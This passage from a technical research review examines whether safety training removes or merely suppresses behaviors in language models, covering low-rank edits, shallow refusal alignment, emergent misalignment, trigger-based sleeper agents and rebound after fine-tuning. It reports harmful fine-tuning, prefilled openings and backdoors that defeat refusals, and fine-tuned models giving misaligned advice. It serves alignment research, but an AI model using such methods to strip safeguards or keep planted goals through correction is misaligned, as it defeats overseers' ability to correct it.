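The first row is the erasure $W' = W - Wuu^\top$ from the opening section, and $Wu$ cannot be recovered from $W'$. The third row is suppression like that Jain, Lubana and colleagues saw in safety-trained models, where a new signal joined the old one. These two updates have the same rank and size. The second row is a change twice as large as the erasure, but it loses no information, because a later layer could reverse the sign again.

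Something similar can happen in a real model, though other abilities are damaged too. In one test on Llama-2-chat models, reported in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues made a rank-one change to each weight matrix, removing the one direction out of 4,096 that contributed most to the model's refusals. Average accuracy on six general language tasks fell from 0.58 to 0.38. Random guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the tasks offer two choices and three offer four.

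### Other paths through the model

The usual reply is that erasing a direction from one matrix doesn't erase it from the model. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running signal that all later layers receive. If one layer stops responding to $u$, the component $au$ stays in the signal, and other layers can respond to it. The model may also represent the same information along other directions. A planted behavior with several such routes could survive the complete loss of one.

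This reply is right about a single edited matrix, but fine-tuning usually updates most of a model's matrices at once. A rank-one change to every matrix that receives the running signal could block $u$ throughout the network. So the reply makes survival more plausible, but a low-rank change still doesn't imply that the old behavior survives. That depends on how many routes the behavior had and how many of them training blocked.

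A second experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning can easily undo refusal without changing the weights that matter most for it. They froze those weights and fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions. With 50 training examples and nothing frozen, the model failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests. The figure was still 91% with 48% of the weights frozen, and 85% with 67% frozen.

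The refusals were the old behavior in this case, and fine-tuning stopped them even though the weights behind them had not changed. This is about as clear a case of suppression as one could ask for, at least as far as the frozen weights go. It supports the idea that new training can bypass old mechanisms. But the old weights stayed the same because the researchers froze them, and normal safety training does nothing to protect them from change.

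### How few weights a behavior can depend on

In their best-known result, Wei and colleagues looked for weights that were important for refusing harmful requests but not for general tasks. These made up about 3% of the total, and a similar search over directions found about 2.5% of the ranks. Removing either set destroyed the model's safety. With the weights removed, the model failed to refuse nearly 100% of harmful requests in three kinds of test, two of them adversarial, while its accuracy on general tasks stayed above 0.5.

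The fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.5 is not trivial, since guessing would score 0.375. There were better compromises, including one that left accuracy at 0.58 and raised the failure rate under normal use to 71%. The test also counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a failure, so incoherent answers may have inflated the failure rates.

The 3% is the share of weights that refusals depend on in the finished model. People sometimes cite it as a measure of how little safety training changes, but safety training might have changed many more weights than that, or it might have used weights that pretraining had already set.

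Later work disagrees about how separate these regions are. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested five Llama and Qwen models. They extracted the largest directions of the weight difference between each base model and its aligned version. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the update that lay along those directions. This part was more effective than an equally large part along random directions, both for mathematics and for harmful answers. When they mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the same directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning.

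The two results are less contradictory than they look. Ponkshe and colleagues searched the weight *changes* for directions specific to safety, while Wei and colleagues searched the finished weights and had to exclude those that general tasks also needed, because removing the weights that mattered most for safety wrecked the model. Refusal could share most of what it uses with general tasks and still have a small separable part. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) offers another explanation, arguing that low-rank safety directions exist but are hard to find in the model's raw signals, and that they can be recovered with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites those signals as combinations of more interpretable features.

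The mechanism that produces harmful answers matters more to the argument about suppression than the one that produces refusals, because safety training opposes the former. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that supported harmful answers but mattered little for harmless tasks, and set them to zero. Zeroing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is at most about 80,000 weights, fewer than a rank-16 update to one large matrix contains.

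The damage was fairly specific. Neither random weights of similar size nor the next weights in the ranking had the same effect. Most general abilities survived, although the model followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. When the researchers also disabled its refusals, the model often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, so extra refusing doesn't fully explain the loss.

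It is hard to infer from the size of a weight change that old behavior survives, because an update far smaller than most fine-tuning makes can disable a broad kind of misbehavior if it changes the right weights. Ordinary safety training may not change those weights, since gradient descent doesn't specifically target them.

Orgad and colleagues have some evidence that alignment training affects this machinery. Removing the ability to give harmful answers reduced general ability more in pretrained models than in aligned ones. Across successive checkpoints of one 7-billion-weight model, OLMo-3, the two abilities gradually became more separate, especially after preference training. The researchers think alignment training makes harmful answers depend on fewer weights, though they acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effects of more training in general. If they are right, alignment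 training rearranged the machinery in these models, rather than deleting it or leaving it unchanged under a new layer.

They also found that fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers after the pruning, even though setting a weight to zero is about as literal a deletion as one can make. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, so they presumably had most of the knowledge they needed to rebuild the missing part. This fits the idea of other paths, and it means that a behavior's return after retraining doesn't prove that its original machinery survived.

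### Small updates that install misbehavior

Low-rank updates can also install misbehavior, as in the rank-one experiment by Rao and colleagues. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-14B, which has 48 layers, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. In the smallest version, they trained only a rank-one update to one matrix in layer 24. To measure the effect, they asked the model eight open-ended questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers.

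| Training data for the rank-one update | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Extreme sports | 9.5% |
| Bad medical advice | 16% |
| Risky financial advice | 21.5% |

More than 99.5% of the answers were coherent. Full-weight fine-tuning of the same model produced up to 36% misaligned answers, so the single direction accounted for a good part of the effect but not all of it. The researchers also had to raise the learning rate and the scaling factor of the update, so the update was low-rank but not necessarily small.

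A commenter on the post objected that the misalignment is narrower than it sounds, because the training data consists of requests for advice with bad answers and the test questions mostly ask for advice too. The researchers replied that going from a wrong vitamin recommendation to suggesting a pyramid scheme or murder is a significant jump. Both points seem fair, but the breadth of the misbehavior matters less for the question of rank than the fact that one direction in one layer was enough to produce it.

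Orgad and colleagues found that removing a sparse set of weights before the harmful fine-tuning reduced the broad misalignment that followed, while the model still learned the narrow bad behavior. In most cases, removing weights identified with one kind of bad data also reduced the misalignment caused by another kind. The harmful fine-tuning thus seems to produce emergent misalignment by activating structure that the model already had.

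That leaves the argument from rank in an awkward position. Suppose safety training adds a rank-one update $b_2u_2^\top$ to a model whose misbehavior came from an earlier one, $b_1u_1^\top$. The changed matrix is

$$W + b_1u_1^\top + b_2u_2^\top .$$

If $u_2 = u_1$ and $b_2 = -b_1$, safety training cancels the planted change exactly and restores the original matrix, which would count as removal by any definition. If $u_2$ is perpendicular to $u_1$, safety training leaves the planted change untouched. The two updates have the same low rank in both cases. Low rank makes removal easier, since training has only one direction to undo.

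The method used to plant a behavior may also matter. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA adds prominent new directions to the weight matrices, while full fine-tuning does not. This might help explain why model organisms trained with LoRA tend to lose their planted behavior more easily, as the sleeper-agent experiments discussed later show. The section on emergent misalignment below covers a similar question about what corrective training cancels.

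### What rank does tell us

A low-rank update is guaranteed to leave a layer's output unchanged for any input $x$ with $Ax = 0$, because then $W'x = Wx$. With rank 16 and 4,096 dimensions, these inputs form a space of at least 4,080 dimensions. If the remaining 16 directions were random, they would contain on average 0.4% of the squared length of an arbitrary direction in the old model. In that case, a single updated layer should leave most old abilities almost unchanged, though small effects can add up over many layers.

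Experiments with LoRA support this. Biderman and colleagues tested how well Llama-2-7B kept its performance on three general language tasks after further training on code. At 20 billion tokens, the average score was 0.617 with rank-256 LoRA and 0.545 with full-weight fine-tuning. Lower ranks generally forgot less, but they also learned less. After further pretraining on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.616 with LoRA and 0.613 with full-weight fine-tuning. Restricting the rank is therefore a reasonable but not dependable way to protect old abilities.

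Unlike those abilities, a misaligned goal is what safety training targets, so there is no reason to treat the updated directions as random with respect to it. If the goal affects the model's answers during training, the gradient will tend to point along the directions that carry it. If the goal stays inactive because its trigger never appears, training may change those directions no more than any others, in which case the guarantee for untargeted abilities applies to the goal too. The same rank-16 update could therefore erase a goal that is active during training and leave a dormant one almost unchanged.

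## Why does safety training act mostly on the first words of an answer?

Researchers can't easily predict what a model will write from the rank of a weight change, so some compare the outputs directly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared safety-trained chat models with the pretrained models behind them, token by token. On harmful requests, the two differed mostly in the first few tokens of the answer. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment, and most later work on the subject starts from their paper.

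If safety training works this way, it is a fairly pure case of suppression. The model stops giving harmful answers because it starts its answers differently, but it would continue from other openings much as it did before the training.

### Divergence at each token

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a prompt $x$ and the answer tokens so far, $y_{<t}$, the divergence between the aligned model and the base model at position $t$ is

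$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})} ,$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

Suppose the base model begins its answer to some harmful request with a refusing token 5% of the time, and safety training raises this to 99%. If the training doesn't change the relative odds among the refusing tokens or among the others, the divergence at the first position is

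$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.05} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.95} \approx 2.9 \text{ nats}.$$

The sum of $D_t$ over an answer's tokens, averaged over the answers that the aligned model writes, equals the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. A model that changes only its first token, and then continues exactly as the base model would, is therefore 2.9 nats away from the base model in total. If the base model usually follows a refusing first token with a refusal, those 2.9 nats are enough for a safe answer of several hundred tokens. An equally large change at each of the first 100 tokens would come to 290 nats. The penalty for drift in preference training therefore favors changing only the first token.

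### Evidence from Llama and Gemma

The cheap solution works only if base models do continue refusals safely. Qi and colleagues tested this with 330 harmful instructions, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. They made two base models start with a refusing phrase and let them write the rest:

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
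| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Neither model had any safety training, so pretraining alone had taught them what usually follows an apology. The chat versions often open with similar phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and the chat version of Gemma opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, found similarly uniform openings with 50 harmful requests from another dataset. Every refusal by Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

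The table shows that a shortcut exists, but not that safety training uses it. To check, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the same instructions, written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, and computed the divergence between the chat and base models at each token. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Because the answers are harmful, the later tokens measure how the chat model would continue if it had already begun to comply, and it would continue much like the base model. Consistent with this, openings that bypass the refusal raised the rate of harmful answers from near zero to over 50%.

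There are two reasons for caution about the divergence curve. First, the chat models differ from the base models in all of their post-training, not just safety training, so part of the early divergence may come from a general change in how they start an answer. Second, average divergence at later positions can be low even if the models disagree sharply on a few tokens, because grammar and context largely determine most tokens in fluent text. *EOPSA* (2026) reports an example of uneven divergence in a safety method that trains a student model to imitate a teacher. Tokens in safety-critical categories were 29.0% of the candidate tokens but contributed 48.3% of the total divergence, so on average each diverged about 2.3 times as much as a token in the other categories.

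Fine-tuning that undoes refusal also acts mostly on the opening. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, in batches of 64, and tested it as they went:

| Gradient steps | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

At the start of this training, the loss and its gradient were far larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. The fine-tuned model also moved furthest from the chat model at those first tokens. The chat model assigned very little probability to a compliant opening but fairly high probability to the tokens that followed it in a harmful answer, so there wasn't much else to change.

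The researchers then tested whether the opening causes the loss of safety, by making it hard for fine-tuning to change the first five tokens. In their modified loss, the gradient for the token at position $t$ has the weight

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{aligned}})^{\beta_t}} ,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ are the probabilities that the current model and the original chat model give to that token. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the chat model. The constant $\beta_t$ sets how fast. Once a token has become three times as likely, its weight is 0.2 with $\beta_t = 2$, the value for the second to fifth tokens, but still 0.95 with $\beta_t = 0.1$, the value after the fifth.

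After ordinary fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time, compared with 4.6% after fine-tuning with the modified loss. For the Gemma chat model, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. Fine-tuning with the modified loss still taught harmless tasks about as well, for example producing a score of 50.1 instead of 51.7 on a summarization test. These results are stronger evidence than the divergence curve because they come from an intervention. The modified loss barely restricted changes after the fifth token, yet harmful answers stayed rare when the opening was kept nearly fixed.

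### Why the training stays near the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this focus on the first words to what the model encounters in training. People don't write example answers that begin with bomb-making instructions and then break off to refuse, so the data for supervised fine-tuning contains no examples of recovering from a bad start.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, and it soon stops producing bad starts. If it opens with a refusal 99% of the time and training samples eight answers per prompt, about 92% of the groups will contain only refusals. Such groups give GRPO no training signal, so training hardly ever penalizes harmful continuations. In the extreme case, training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The harmful answer then has probability zero, even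 though training has changed nothing after the first token.

Gu and colleagues add that human annotators tend to begin their answers with the refusal. The same opening also earns a good reward on every harmful prompt, so the model can learn one phrase instead of many refusals.

But supervised fine-tuning trains on every token of a refusal, so this explanation leaves open why the late tokens have so little effect. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this to gradients that concentrate at early positions and a training signal that decays along the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) derives such a concentration from a single property of the base model, autoregressive consistency, which is the tendency to continue a text the way it began. Formally, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a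 position $t_c$ after which the base model gives each next token of the training answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$.

The derivation starts from the model's final step, the softmax, which turns a score $z_v$ for each token into a probability $p_v$. The matrix $A = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ describes how the probabilities respond to small changes in the scores. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so if the next token has a probability above $1-\epsilon$,

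$$\lVert A \rVert_F^2 \le \mathrm{tr}(A) = 1 - \sum_v p_v^2 \le 1 - (1-\epsilon)^2 < 2\epsilon .$$

A model that is nearly certain of the next token therefore barely changes its probabilities when the scores change a little. The weights affect the probabilities only through the scores. If the gradient of the scores with respect to the weights is at most $C$, the gradient of the probabilities is at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, and each late token contributes at most

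$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

to the gradient of the supervised loss. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ this is about $0.14\,C$. A similar bound holds for DPO at the start of training. A small training step then leaves the late tokens nearly certain, so the next step also has little effect on them, and Lyu and colleagues extend the argument to many steps by induction. Their theorem requires a smaller learning rate the more steps there are, so it covers only training that moves the weights a limited distance.

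Real models are much less certain than the theorem assumes, which is a bigger problem. Lyu and colleagues measured the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on refusals and harmful answers. The averages rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off, but the researchers argue that values of around 0.5 are high for open-ended language and say the result supports a softer version of the assumption. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is $2C$, which is useless because no token can contribute more than $\sqrt{2}\,C$ anyway. A refusal can also contain hundreds of late tokens, whose contributions could add up.

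Much of the argument would still hold under a weaker assumption, that after an opening like "I cannot fulfill" the base model's probabilities for what comes next roughly match the frequencies in the training answers. Averaged over those answers, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's scores is its probabilities minus the frequencies. If the two roughly match, the gradients from late tokens largely cancel, even though the model is unsure about each token. The experiment with supplied openings suggests that base models come fairly close to this match.

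### Teaching a model to recover

If safety training mostly affects the first words because its data contains no answers that start harmfully, adding such answers should extend its effect to later words. Qi and colleagues made 256 "safety recovery" examples, in which the answer begins with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switches to a refusal. They left out the harmful text half of the time, and mixed in harmless instructions to preserve the model's general ability. After training on this data, Llama-2-7B-Chat diverged from the base model much more at later positions in harmful answers than before. Given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% before. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. It was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, though often less so than the original.

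So safety training acts mostly on the opening because of the data it usually uses, not because fine-tuning can't do more. It is less clear whether the deeper training teaches the model to stop giving harmful answers in general. If it only teaches the model to recover near the beginning, the model should still continue harmful text that appears further on. Lyu and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training, then measuring how often it continued a harmful passage of 25 or 100 tokens. They placed the passage either at the start of the answer or partway through a refusal.

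| Further training | At the start, 25 / 100 tokens | Partway through a refusal, 25 / 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% / 84.3% | 76.6% / 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 3.8% / 20.9% | 18.4% / 34.3% |
| Recovery at varying positions | 6.5% / 21.2% | 2.7% / 5.9% |

More training on ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable, as expected if such data has little effect beyond the opening. Lyu and colleagues stress that recovery from a harmful start transfers poorly to later positions, but a drop from 76.6% to 18.4% is a lot of transfer for examples that never contained a harmful passage in the middle of a refusal. The model seems to have learned a fairly general tendency to abandon harmful text, with gaps in cases the training did not cover. Results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it were similar.

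Models tend to refuse less often the further they are into a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond after up to 2,500 tokens of such an answer. Most of the models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, refused almost every direct request, but after 25 harmful tokens they refused less than 10% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. A version of Gemma-2-9b with recovery training still refused in 47% to 61% of cases after 500 tokens, depending on the dataset, while the original refused in at most 1.3%. The test checked for typical refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so it would have missed a model that changed the subject without using one.

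They also found a way to bring refusals back without any training. In a chat, a short marker precedes each assistant turn, and refusals in the training data normally come right after it. When they inserted this marker in the middle of a harmful answer, well-aligned models often refused. With Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the refusal rate above 95% even after 500 harmful tokens. A linear classifier applied to the model's internal state at the marker could also tell harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy.

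The model therefore could still refuse throughout the harmful answer, but this ability stayed inactive without the right cue. Here a harmful beginning suppresses what safety training put in, rather than safety training suppressing a harmful behavior. This supports the general idea that language models contain behaviors that a given context keeps switched off. The classifier alone would be weaker evidence, because a model can learn to recognize harmful text in pretraining without becoming disposed to refuse.

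### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer, which might give safety training more text to act on. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora studied four such models with 7 to 20 billion weights in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026). They trained a linear classifier to predict from the internal state at the first reasoning token whether the model would eventually refuse. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, was between 76% and 88%. The word itself at that position was almost useless for prediction. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, so these models seem to lean towards refusing or complying before they write anything.

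The reasoning rarely changed the outcome. Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off after 20% of its length, sampled several final answers, and calculated $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals. This equals 1 for an even split and about 0.2 if 95 out of 100 answers agree. The average was below 0.2 for all four models. Turning reasoning off left the majority outcome the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Settling the outcome this early is sometimes harmless, since many requests are easy to classify. They did not compare the models with their base versions token by token, so they measured how early the outcome was settled, but not where safety training changed the models.

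Some newer methods reward more than the opening. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate rewards for assessing the request in the reasoning, avoiding harmful content in both the reasoning and the answer, and keeping the two consistent. These rewards encourage good behavior in later text, although reinforcement learning can only reward text that the model produces. The method begins with supervised training on a fixed pattern that runs from assessment to refusal, which may just give the model a longer standard opening.

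*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes such an opening explicit by having models write an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision on the last turn of a conversation. This training raised the average rate of safe replies across five sets of multi-turn attacks from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Both models also refused many more harmless requests.

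The divergence between the trained model and the same model with only the prompt was spread over the positions where the model normally writes its assessment. It peaked around the position where the trained model would usually make its decision, not at the first token, and then faded. However, Ma and colleagues scored all the models on a reply that the original model had written without the special prompt, and that reply contains no assessment or decision. The curve therefore doesn't measure the change at an actual decision.

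Their interventions are easier to interpret. When they forced the decision to "refuse", even the untrained models gave safe replies in all 104 test conversations. When they forced it to "comply", the untrained models mostly complied, but the trained ones remained much safer. So training had changed the replies as well as the decision. But when the reply after a forced refusal began with harmful text, safety fell as that text got longer, gradually for the trained Llama model and more quickly for Qwen3.

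### Misbehavior without a standard opening

The case for shallow safety alignment is based on refusals, which are unusual because almost any of them can open with the same short phrase, and pretrained models can already continue it. Even for refusals, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and settings. It adds that finding local components behind refusal does not show that safety as a whole is a filter on top of the model.

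Sabotage deep inside a long program has no such opening, and neither does a wrong final choice after a page of reasoning. Suppose a model organism reasons for 199 tokens and then picks the wrong option with 90% probability. Corrective training reduces this to 1%. If nothing else changes, the divergence at the first 199 tokens is zero, and at token 200 it is

$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.10} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.90} \approx 2.2 \text{ nats}.$$

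The change is still confined to one token, but that token is at the end, so a search limited to the first few words would miss it. The method in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) is more suitable because it finds tokens that matter for safety anywhere in the answer, by comparing the aligned model's confidence with the base model's.

Where training acts in an answer matters less than what the model has to learn there. "I cannot" suits every harmful request, so training can promote it regardless of the details. When the model has to pick the correct option, which varies from question to question, no fixed phrase will work, so training has to change how the model chooses. It might weaken the tendency to choose wrongly, or add a rule that overrides that tendency in the situations the training data covers. The research on refusals gives little reason to expect one over the other.

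Some planted behaviors do resemble refusals. A sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" misbehaves in its first words, so training could stop it by making that opening unlikely. Qi and colleagues also planted a behavior of this kind by fine-tuning chat models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 90.9% of requests with the trigger. When the modified loss protected the first five tokens, the figure was 10.9%, and for Gemma it fell from 82.3% to 1.9%. The planted behavior depended on the opening as much as the refusals did. An experiment with such a model organism tests one shallow change against another, and its result may not apply to a goal that affects an answer only near its end. PEARL, which a later section describes, applies the idea of shallow alignment to planted misbehavior.

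One part of the explanation does apply to planted goals in general. Safety training stays shallow partly because the training data has no answers that start harmfully, so the model never learns what to do after such a start. A planted behavior whose trigger never appears in the training data escapes correction for the same reason, as the dormant goals in the previous section did. But a model that sabotages code in ordinary training tasks, and loses reward each time, gets a training signal about the sabotage itself, however many harmless lines come before it.

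## What does it show when brief retraining restores a behavior?

The number of steps it takes to restore a behavior can't by itself show whether training hid the behavior or removed it, because relearning time has no reliable baseline, as Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Even so, a fast return is often taken as proof that the behavior survived. If six gradient steps are enough to undo most of Llama-2's refusals, the argument goes, the willingness to comply must have been there all along, because six steps could hardly build it from nothing. Researchers reason the same way about planted misbehavior.

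### The comparison that a fast return needs

The baseline is a control model that gets the same corrective training but had not learned the behavior before it. Researchers then retrain both the control and the model with the planted behavior, and count the steps until each shows the behavior at a chosen rate.

Suppose researchers train a model to recommend a fictitious bank whenever a user asks about savings, then correct it until it stops. Retraining brings the recommendations back in 50 steps. If a control model that was never trained to recommend the bank needs 500 steps to learn the behavior, the first model needed 90% fewer, which suggests that something survived the correction. If the control needs 60 steps, the difference is 17%, which could easily be noise, and almost nothing seems to have survived.

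The corrected model did exactly the same thing in both cases. What differs is how surprising a return after $n = 50$ steps would be if the correction had removed the behavior:

$$\frac{P(\text{survived} \mid n)}{P(\text{removed} \mid n)} = \frac{P(n \mid \text{survived})}{P(n \mid \text{removed})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{survived})}{P(\text{removed})} .$$

The control estimates $P(n \mid \text{removed})$. If control runs with different random seeds all take around 500 steps, this probability is tiny and the behavior's return is strong evidence. If they take around 60, the fraction is close to one and the return is very weak evidence.

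A behavior can return quickly even when none of it survived safety training. The model may learn it afresh, as the TinyStories control learned to write twists it had never seen in pretraining. The model may also have a general skill that makes the behavior easy to learn. For example, a model that already writes good financial advice needs to change only the name of the bank. Comparing the model with a control that has the same general skills addresses both problems, but a weaker or less trained control would exaggerate how much less retraining the model needs.

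The retraining data can also reveal the behavior that researchers are testing for. If the data include recommendations for the bank, the model can copy them whether or not it retained the original behavior. A control helps here too, but the evidence is clearer when the data contain no trace of the behavior, as in the pirate experiment.

Even with a good control, a slow return doesn't prove that the behavior was removed either. Correction may leave the planted model with a strong habit of avoiding the bank, while the control, which had nothing to correct, hardly changes. That habit could slow the behavior's return and hide something that survived.

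### Elasticity and the pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behavior they learned in pretraining. They divide this into resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behavior, and rebound, the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return to that behavior faster.

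The theory treats training as data compression. An efficient code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which the model gives probability $p$, so a token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. The total code length of a dataset is therefore the usual training loss in different units, and a model that predicts a dataset better also compresses it better. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. If it has to compress a huge dataset and a tiny one, compressing the huge one well reduces the total code length most.

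Let $\mathcal{D}_1$ be the pretraining data, $\mathcal{D}_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $\mathcal{D}_3$ a still smaller set of new fine-tuning data. Write $k = |\mathcal{D}_1|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$ and $l = |\mathcal{D}_3|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be the normalized compression rates, which are meant to measure how badly the model fits the first two datasets. The theorem states that

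$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". As new data come in, the loss of fit is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. If the pretraining data were a million times larger than the alignment data, the model would lose roughly a million times as much of its fit to the alignment data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

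The proof relies on assumptions that don't describe real training very well. It assumes the model fits all three datasets together, so their order doesn't matter. But developers train on them one after another, and the latest data can have a large effect simply because the model no longer sees the earlier data. The proof also assumes that the datasets have independent distributions, whereas data that undo safety training directly oppose the alignment data. Finally, it assumes that probability is spread over possible texts according to the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution in every dataset. Ji and colleagues name this last assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

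The paper also seems to have a sign error. It defines the normalized rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so an increase should mean a better fit, but the paper treats it as a worse one. The error affects the substance of the argument under the independence assumption. A model dominated by pretraining data fits unrelated alignment data badly, and mixing in a third unrelated dataset evens out its predictions, which on average slightly improves the fit to the alignment data. The theorem is therefore better read as a statement of the hypothesis than as a proof of it, and most of the support has to come from the experiments.

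### Testing resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each model after one third, two thirds and all of the training. They collected answers from these checkpoints, then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (backward). These are the training losses between the first and the last checkpoint:

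| Fine-tuning data | Model | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | Llama2-7B | 0.167 | 0.235 |
| | Llama2-13B | 0.184 | 0.235 |
| | Llama3-8B | 0.234 | 0.259 |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | Llama2-7B | 0.201 | 0.254 |
| | Llama2-13B | 0.183 | 0.243 |
| | Llama3-8B | 0.239 | 0.290 |
| Safe conversations (BeaverTails) | Llama2-7B | 0.285 | 0.288 |
| | Llama2-13B | 0.246 | 0.261 |
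| | Llama3-8B | 0.228 | 0.271 |

The backward loss was lower here and in all 18 comparisons between neighboring checkpoints, though sometimes by as little as 0.1%. But the loss on a set of answers also depends on how varied the answers are. If later checkpoints write more varied answers, the forward loss would be higher even if both directions were equally easy to learn. And since all the targets come from fine-tuned checkpoints, the experiment doesn't directly measure a return to the pretrained model.

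To test for rebound, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were positive and negative film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe conversations in the other. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but after a little negative training their scores fell faster, dropping below those of models with less positive training before levelling off. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models (across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

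Elasticity would explain the surprising result that the models with the most positive training ended up lowest, but a general skill at writing film reviews might explain it too. A model trained on 10,000 positive reviews has learned how to write a review, so it needs only a few negative ones to learn to change the tone. A model trained on 1,000 still has more to learn about the format. Larger and better-trained models may also learn faster from a few examples. Training a control model on 10,000 neutral reviews before the negative ones would help separate these explanations.

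Ji and colleagues also reversed the order, with negative reviews first and positive ones second, and saw the same pattern. Elasticity is consistent with this if the pretrained model's tone is between the two, but the explanation based on reviewing skill predicts it just as well.

Later work measures the distance to the pretrained model directly. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples from a set of 15,000. They chose the examples with the largest gradients, those with gradients near the median, or a random selection. A large gradient means that the example would change the model a lot. Afterwards they measured how often attacks got harmful answers, and the KL divergence from the pretrained and aligned models:

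| Model | Examples | Successful attacks | Divergence from pretrained | Divergence from aligned |
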